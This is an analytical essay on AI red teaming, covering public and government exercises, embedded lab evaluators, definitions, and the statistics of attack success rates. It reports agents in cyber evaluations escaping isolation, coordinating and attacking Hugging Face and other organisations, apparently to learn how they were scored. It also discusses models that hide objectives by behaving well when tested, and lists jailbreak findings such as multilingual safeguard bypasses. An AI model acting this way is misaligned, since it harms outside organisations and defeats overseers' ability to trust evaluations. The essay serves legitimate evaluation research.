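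Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence argued in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that public exercises bring in a wider range of views than a typical professional team. This is probably true, and the organisers paid for 220 students to attend. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* objects that such events let the public judge only systems that companies have already built. For example, a nurse might have told the hospital's supplier that a chatbot should not give doses at all, but by the time of a public test the supplier has already decided whether it will.

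### The unpublished findings of 2024

A smaller exercise in October 2024 grew out of NIST's ARIA pilot. Humane Intelligence ran it at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security, with what Kennedy and colleagues call "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". They report that the organisers chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers in the earlier online exercise and split it into two groups. Four companies submitted models or applications. The groups tried to cause failures in six risk categories and judged whether NIST's Generative AI Profile was useful for planning such attacks.

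The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 people took part in the study, which was run within NIST's programme. They tested systems including Meta's Llama model and software that makes video avatars, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Participants also reportedly found some of the Profile's categories too vague to use, which mattered to NIST and everyone who relied on the Profile.

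The participants wrote a report, but nobody published it. In *unofficial publication* (2025), one person who apparently took part in the same exercise confirms this, notes that it was January 2025 and tells readers to "draw your own conclusions". The Decoder, citing WIRED, says that several people familiar with the matter blamed a wish to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

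Good evidence shows that the findings stayed private, but the political explanation depends mostly on anonymous sources. Still, the usual reasons for secrecy don't explain it well, because the companies had volunteered their systems and sent representatives, and an editor could have removed the working attacks. Keeping the findings private also seems inconsistent with Trump's 2025 action plan, which, according to The Decoder, calls for this kind of testing.

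NIST did publish results from the original ARIA pilot, which is easy to confuse with the CAMLIS exercise. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) covers seven applications from five organisations. NIST (2025) issued the report that November, and it includes the instructions for red teamers and the questionnaire they filled in afterwards. Testers had to state how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and whether they had changed strategy. Under the instructions, a spoiler stands in for private or dangerous information, and an application also fails if it withholds something it is allowed to share.

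Publishing the materials lets readers see more than a claim that testing took place. One meal planner scored 6.30 out of 10 for risk when NIST used a fixed list of prompts, but 3.39 in red teaming. Readers can look up the prompts and consider why the planner scored worse on the fixed list, and another team could repeat the test. In the final calibrated ratings, reviewers of the conversations recorded 49 broken guardrails and 218 cases with none. Those figures cover ordinary use and fixed prompts as well as attacks, so they do not give the red team's success rate. NIST did not name the applications, so a hospital could not use the results to choose one.

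### Testing without an invitation

Independent researchers can avoid many of these restrictions by testing a public product without asking the developer. They agree only to the terms that every user accepts, but those terms often forbid attempts to get past safeguards. The developer could close a researcher's account or threaten to sue.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned in 2023 that American laws protecting security research may not cover people who test AI models for harmful answers. It asked agencies to clarify how far those protections reach, including those in a 2015 law that limits liability for sharing information about cyber threats, and to extend them where they fall short.

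Other proposals ask companies to act without waiting for the law. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and not to close their accounts for doing so. The promise about accounts matters because a researcher who loses access has to stop, even if nobody sues her. A safe harbor needs conditions, or a fraudster who is caught could claim to be a researcher. Requiring testers to report their findings and avoid harming other users would exclude most fraudsters. However, a company can withdraw its promise, and the promise does not bind prosecutors.

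Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a trial of one reporting system at DEF CON in August 2024, where 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They earned cash for showing that the public needed better information about the model's purpose, abilities or dangers. A panel that included staff from OLMo's safety programme decided which reports justified a payment or a change to the model's documentation.

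If the hospital's supplier used this system, a tester would need more than one wrong dose. She might collect enough wrong answers to show that the chatbot's instructions should warn against using it for children. This avoids treating every bad reply as a flaw, and it produces a correction that anyone can read. The developer's staff still judge reports about their own product, so a researcher whose report they reject would need somewhere else to take it.

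### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In 2026 developers began to address the problem of secrecy in a different way, by letting a few outsiders see almost everything. Apollo Research argued for this approach on 29 September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Outsiders who test this late miss anything that went wrong while the company was training the model or using it internally. They also can't tell whether the company monitors its models properly or how it responds to a warning.

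Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been the first to pledge "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, on 12 September (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. The evaluators' work is broader than red teaming, but it can include attacks. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that strong red teaming does not get models to undermine the controls on them.

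Anthropic has started to carry out its promise. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun work. Clubic reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require it to remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

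Anthropic also works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting company that it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. The rule is sensible because a consultant who publishes a damaging finding may lose that other business as well as the evaluation contract.

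OpenAI has moved more slowly and promised less access. Its announcement of 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months "with scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and has only a preliminary agreement with OpenAI on a second assessment. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers but will also publish what it learns.

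Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The terms he quotes support him, since OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. An employee who notices something strange can follow it into another project, but an assessor with access to one training run may have to ask permission.

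OpenAI's staff may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. An evaluator who depends on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid to talk, whatever access the contract allows.

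Gyges doubts that METR can restrain even Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss what it publishes, because a company that ended the arrangement after a critical report would draw the attention it wanted to avoid.

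The public will still see the conclusions but not most of the evidence, so the most useful term in these agreements is the evaluators' right to describe what they could not see. Apollo can publish the questions it could not assess, explain how cuts affect its conclusions and report that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said. Readers of an ordinary system card cannot find out what the company left out. Apollo's four months will not end before March 2027.

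## Five exercises tested against the definitions

Even someone who could read every record of a test would still have to decide whether it was red teaming and how much its result proved. Suppose the hospital's chatbot runs on a model powerful enough for Article 55 of the EU AI Act to apply, and the model's developer reports five exercises as red teaming:

- In a public prompting session, 200 volunteers each spend 50 minutes at a laptop, as at DEF CON, trying to get bad medical advice or offensive replies.
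- In an automated run, an engineer has a program send 5,000 attack prompts from a fixed collection, and a second model judges the replies.
- A biologist works alone through a written list of laboratory questions, using a version of the model whose refusals the developer has switched off.
- A security team, with the company's permission, tries to copy the model's weights from the company's network.
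- In a cyber test, an engineer connects the model to hacking tools as an agent and tells it to break into a set of practice servers.

In the table, "probably" and "doubtful" mark answers a reasonable reader could dispute. The last column counts how many of Inie and colleagues' five features each exercise has: a search for limits, no malice, manual work, team effort and an "alchemist mindset".

| Exercise | Order 14110 | NIST's cybersecurity glossary | NIST's Generative AI Profile | EU duty of adversarial testing | Five features |
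|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public session | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful | 4 (team effort disputed) |
| Automated run | Yes | No | Probably | Probably | 2 |
| Biologist, refusals off | Probably | No | Probably | Doubtful | 2 (search for limits disputed) |
| Attempted theft of weights | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No | 4 (all disputed) |
| Cyber test of an agent | Probably | No | Probably | Doubtful | 1 (search for limits disputed) |

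None of the five exercises meets every definition without qualification. Only the attempted theft meets the glossary's definition, and it fits the AI definitions worst.

### The disputed answers

The public session is the easiest to classify. It is a structured search for harmful outputs, and the Profile lists members of the public among its types of tester. It is doubtful that the session would fulfil the EU duty, because the Act is concerned with large-scale harm, which these volunteers are not looking for. A session on help with cyberattacks would be more likely to fulfil it. Whether the public session is a team effort is disputed, because the volunteers at DEF CON competed for individual points, but Inie and colleagues used "team" loosely enough to include volunteers who borrow one another's prompts.

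Order 14110 covers the automated run, since it mentions dedicated teams only as the usual arrangement. The Profile's definition also covers it if read literally, but NIST's later usage raises a doubt, because its ARIA programme limits red teaming to work "by human testers" and would class this run as model testing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, counts both automated and human testing as red teaming, and recommends automated attacks for breadth and human adversaries for depth. For the EU duty, the prompts are plainly adversarial, but a provider that used an old collection of prompts might fall short of the state-of-the-art methods that signatories of the Code of Practice have accepted.

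The biologist and cyber exercises both measure how well a model performs a dangerous task. This fits poorly with the order's search for flaws, but the reporting clause printed in the Federal Register (2023) calls such tests "red-team testing". The Profile's first description probably covers both exercises too, because it counts harmful outputs as flaws, but its second description covers neither, because it calls for stress-testing safeguards.

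Under EU law, both exercises are clearly evaluations of a kind the Code encourages. They are less clearly adversarial, since nobody is working against the model. They count as a search for limits only if "limits" includes the extent of what a model knows or can do. Neither exercise has many of the other features, because the biologist works alone and methodically, and the agent performs most of the work in the cyber test.

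The cyber test would fit the word "adversarial" better if the engineer tried to make the agent misbehave. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) usefully distinguishes red teams for language models, which test whether a prompt produces harmful text, from red teams for agents, which test whether a sequence of inputs across tools and sessions produces a harmful action. An agent that breaks into a practice server on request does no harm, but it would if it deleted a hospital's backups because a stranger emailed it instructions to do so. The glossary excludes the cyber test for a different reason, which is that practice servers protect no real organisation.

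The attempted theft matches the definition in NIST's cybersecurity glossary, since authorised people imitate an attacker against an organisation's defences. Under Order 14110, the answer depends on whether the company's network is an "AI system". The server that runs the model probably is, but the receptionist's computer probably isn't. The order also listed measures to protect a model's weights separately from red-team results, which suggests that the drafters saw them as different subjects. The Profile suggests red teaming against model extraction, but extraction does not involve taking the file. The EU duty concerns adversarial testing of models, and Article 55 covers the security of the model and its infrastructure in a separate clause.

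This exercise also scores well on Inie and colleagues' list, even though they drew the list from people who attacked language models and the thieves need not send the model any prompts. That is a good reason to use the list as a description of one community in 2022, not as a test of what red teaming is.

Some security specialists want a separate name for work of this kind. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for specifications for "AI security red-teaming" that cover both AI systems and their supporting infrastructure. The experts they consulted ranked this second among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. Three of the writers work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and would benefit from such a standard. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Their proposal would at least prevent a developer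 from citing the public session as evidence that its weights are safe.

The table also partly answers a question Feffer and colleagues asked in 2024, whether red teaming is concrete enough to build regulation on. A rule that specifies one of these five exercises could be concrete enough, but a rule that only requires developers to "red-team the model" is not, because they could comply with whichever exercise is cheapest. In its *Response to NIST RFI* (2024), IAPS similarly asked for guidance that would define and distinguish the many techniques people call red teaming.

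### What a controlled environment requires

Order 14110 and the Profile say that AI red teaming often takes place in a controlled environment, but neither specifies the controls. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes nearly the opposite, an exercise "reflecting real-world conditions". The difference hardly matters with a chatbot, since an answer that gives a wrong dose does no harm if only a tester reads it. But agents can do damage during the test, and in 2026 agents under test reached the systems of real organisations.

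In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

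Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems.

Both companies presumably believed their environments were controlled. A definition therefore has to refer to what an agent can reach, whatever its testers intended. If the hospital lets an agent attack a copy of its records system, the copy should have no working route to the real records or to anybody else's computers. Someone other than the engineer who built the copy should check this before the test starts.

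For the environment to be controlled, the testers also need to notice an escape before the victim does, and they need permission from everyone whose systems the agent might touch. OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own practice servers but not on Hugging Face's systems, so the July attack was not a red-team exercise under the glossary's definition, although the conditions were real.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes a "shadow mode" that combines realism with control. An agent works on real inputs while the surrounding software blocks any action that would change the outside world. The hospital's appointment agent could decide which scans to cancel without cancelling any. Shadow mode suits tests of ordinary work better than tests of hacking, because an agent can't show that it can break into a server if the software blocks every attempt. Hacking tests need realistic copies of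 their targets instead. Gekker and colleagues also want developers to model the risk that an AI system attacks the infrastructure hosting it, which would make the test equipment part of the threat model.

Strict isolation can make a test less informative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in more complex ones, and that red teaming is particularly difficult when several agents interact. A test with one agent and three servers would not have shown what 1,200 agents would do together. Developers can build larger, more realistic copies, which is expensive but puts no one else at risk.

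The attack on Hugging Face was also a finding, because it showed that agents would leave a test meant to measure hacking skill and attack an unrelated company. That behavior fits the order's phrase "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" much better than a score on the practice servers does. A developer that reported only the score would leave out the most important result.

### What a clean result proves

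If the hospital's pharmacists put 300 independent questions about doses to the chatbot and receive no dangerous answer, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent, though not that it is zero. A chatbot that failed 1 per cent of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, chance of giving 300 safe answers in a row, and a higher failure rate would make that chance smaller. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", gives the same answer by dividing three by the number of trials, when none has failed.

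A limit of 1 per cent may not be reassuring. If patients ask the chatbot 50,000 such questions a year, up to 500 answers could be dangerous.

Detecting rarer failures takes far more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many, and how often a test of 520 prompts would miss a failure altogether. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

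| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Chance that 520 trials show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to detect common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If a developer suspects that a danger is too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur thinks it should say so and rely on other evidence instead of building a bigger benchmark. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the actual failure rates of leading models are mostly unknown. But developers can use the calculation before a test to work out what they could claim if it found no failures.

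The claim covers only the kind of input the testers sampled. If the pharmacists wrote all 300 questions in clear English, the result sets no limit on how often the chatbot fails when a parent types half a sentence in Khmer. Kaur compared prompts from two popular benchmarks with 9,089 questions that real users had asked, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. Most of those users were not attackers, so the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

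The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the pharmacists had written 12 questions and reworded each one 25 times. If the chatbot handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so the 300 questions provide less information than 300 independent ones would. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between versions, the standard correction divides 300 by 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent questions. The upper limit then rises from 1 per cent to more than 3 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but the limit would certainly rise.

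When a red teamer chooses each prompt based on the last reply, the prompts are not independent trials. By Kaur's accounting, an expert who sends a hundred prompts this way has completed one trial, and a second trial would need a different tester who starts over. This adaptive search distinguishes red teaming from a benchmark, but it also makes the results much harder to count. A developer that describes one long campaign as "10,000 attempts without a failure" is claiming far more than it has shown.

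One clean campaign can still be strong evidence if the developer knows how good the testers are. To find out, it could give them models it knows to be dangerous, which Kaur calls positive controls, and see how often they discover the danger. Suppose they find it in 90 per cent of dangerous models but also report a failure in 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one. If they instead report failures in 85 per cent of acceptable models, it is only one and a half times as likely. These figures are illustrative, and the rate of false alarms is hard to measure in practice. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build dangerous reference models but almost never publish how often their testers catch them.

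Developers could report simpler facts than these. In its published account of Claude 2, Anthropic said that the model had given a response worse than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and it did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than a refusal. Users would want that number, because they receive individual responses. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact total.

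### Measuring attack success

When attacks succeed, developers and researchers usually report an attack success rate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines this as the share of inputs that succeed. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually report the share of goals that an attacker achieves. The attacker may have many attempts at a single goal, such as obtaining a fake sick note.

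The difference can be large. Suppose each attempt at a goal has a 2 per cent chance of success and the rules allow 50 independent attempts. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the attacker achieves the goal about 64 per cent of the time. A team that made all 50 attempts at each of 100 goals would succeed in about 100 of its 5,000 attempts and achieve about 64 of the goals. After identical tests of identical models, one developer could therefore report a success rate of 2 per cent by counting attempts, and another could report 64 per cent by counting goals.

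The figure of 64 per cent assumes that every goal is equally hard. If attempts always succeeded on two goals out of 100 and never on the other 98, the average would still be 2 per cent, but 50 attempts would achieve no more than one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in an experiment with Meta's Llama 2. As they made the model's replies more random, the average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed over most of the range, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose because more of the requests now had at least a small chance of working. A hospital that knows only the average success rate can't work out how exposed it is to a patient who keeps trying.

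Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from comparisons of this kind. In an earlier study, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded against Llama 2 for 89 per cent of goals, compared with 31 per cent for a rival method. They allowed their own method 392 replies for each goal but judged the rival on one. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but these numbers don't show that it is.

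Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks were necessary. They took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had published and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 50 times, using settings that made the replies highly random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests, compared with the 88 per cent that Chu and colleagues had reported for the best of their 17 jailbreaks. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that simply repeating a request can achieve most of what a sophisticated attack does.

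Some attacks counted as successes in such tests do not show a failure of the model. Those 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so.

The judge can distort the rate as well. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed exactly half the time against two systems, and an automated judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, and the judge catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the safe ones, the reported rate will be 6.7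 per cent, more than three times the true rate.

Srivastava and colleagues at Infosys add that the attack success rate from a single session may not be reproducible, and suggest averaging over repeated runs. Averaging reduces chance variation, but it can't correct for a biased judge or a list of harmless requests. A published rate is therefore useful for comparison only if the developer also states what counted as a success, how many attempts it allowed per goal, how it chose the goals and how often the judge was wrong.

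### What more testing cannot settle

Larger samples and better judges would not solve every problem. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no amount of red teaming can verify certain claims about a model, such as that it has no hidden objective. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test but would behave differently in real use. Its test record would be identical to that of a model with no hidden objective, and another thousand trials would not distinguish them because both would pass.

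Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as that a model's bias is within a certain limit or that it has a particular ability. The pharmacists' questions about doses can support a claim of this kind as long as the chatbot doesn't behave differently for testers. The biologist can show that a model has dangerous knowledge. If she finds none, her evidence that it has none is weaker, since the model may have withheld what it knows.

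One objection is that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices by testing how they behave, without demanding certainty. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what the products can do. An aircraft's wing also doesn't behave differently during an inspection. The reply is convincing for hidden objectives, but less so for the hospital's dose checks, where the more ordinary worry is that the testers asked too few kinds of question.

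Seth and Sankarapu propose supplementing red teaming with evidence from inside the model. One technique is a probe, a simple program that detects a property, such as dishonesty, from the numbers a model computes. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Probes require access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom had when Seth and Sankarapu were writing, in May 2026. Evaluators who now work inside the laboratories may get more access.

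Probes can also mislead, because a probe might detect something that merely accompanies deception in the experiment, and a developer could train its model to pass the probe. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their plan. They want three kinds of internal evidence to agree before anyone relies on them, and they want governments to demand less ambitious claims if the methods do not work. Their position is reasonable, and it would mean that laws should not treat a clean red-team report as proof that a model has no hidden aims.

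### The value of finding failures

Defenders of red teaming can accept all of this and reply that its purpose is to find failures. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red teaming as an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism, because a team looking for examples of bad behaviour, including unforeseen kinds, does not need a valid success rate. If one tester gets the hospital's chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, the supplier can start fixing the problem without knowing whether it happens once in a hundred conversations or once in a million.

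Kaur's calculations support the reply where failures are rare. Suppose a developer tests a model with 520 prompts to learn whether it fails once in 10,000 prompts or half as often. A clean result provides almost no evidence, because the model would usually pass at either rate. A single failure provides about 26 times as much. When failures are common, a clean result is more informative than a single failure. A model that fails once in 100 prompts should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure is mildly reassuring and a clean result is more so. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

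Finding a failure is less useful for deciding which of two models is safer. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that human experts and attack programs can consistently extract harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems. If skilled testers succeed against nearly every model, a success against one of them shows that it is like the others.

The supplier also has to show that a repair worked. A safe answer to the question that originally produced the dangerous dose proves little, because the supplier may have trained the model on that prompt. To claim a failure rate below 1 per cent again, the supplier would need to ask about 300 new, independent questions of the same kind and get no dangerous answers.
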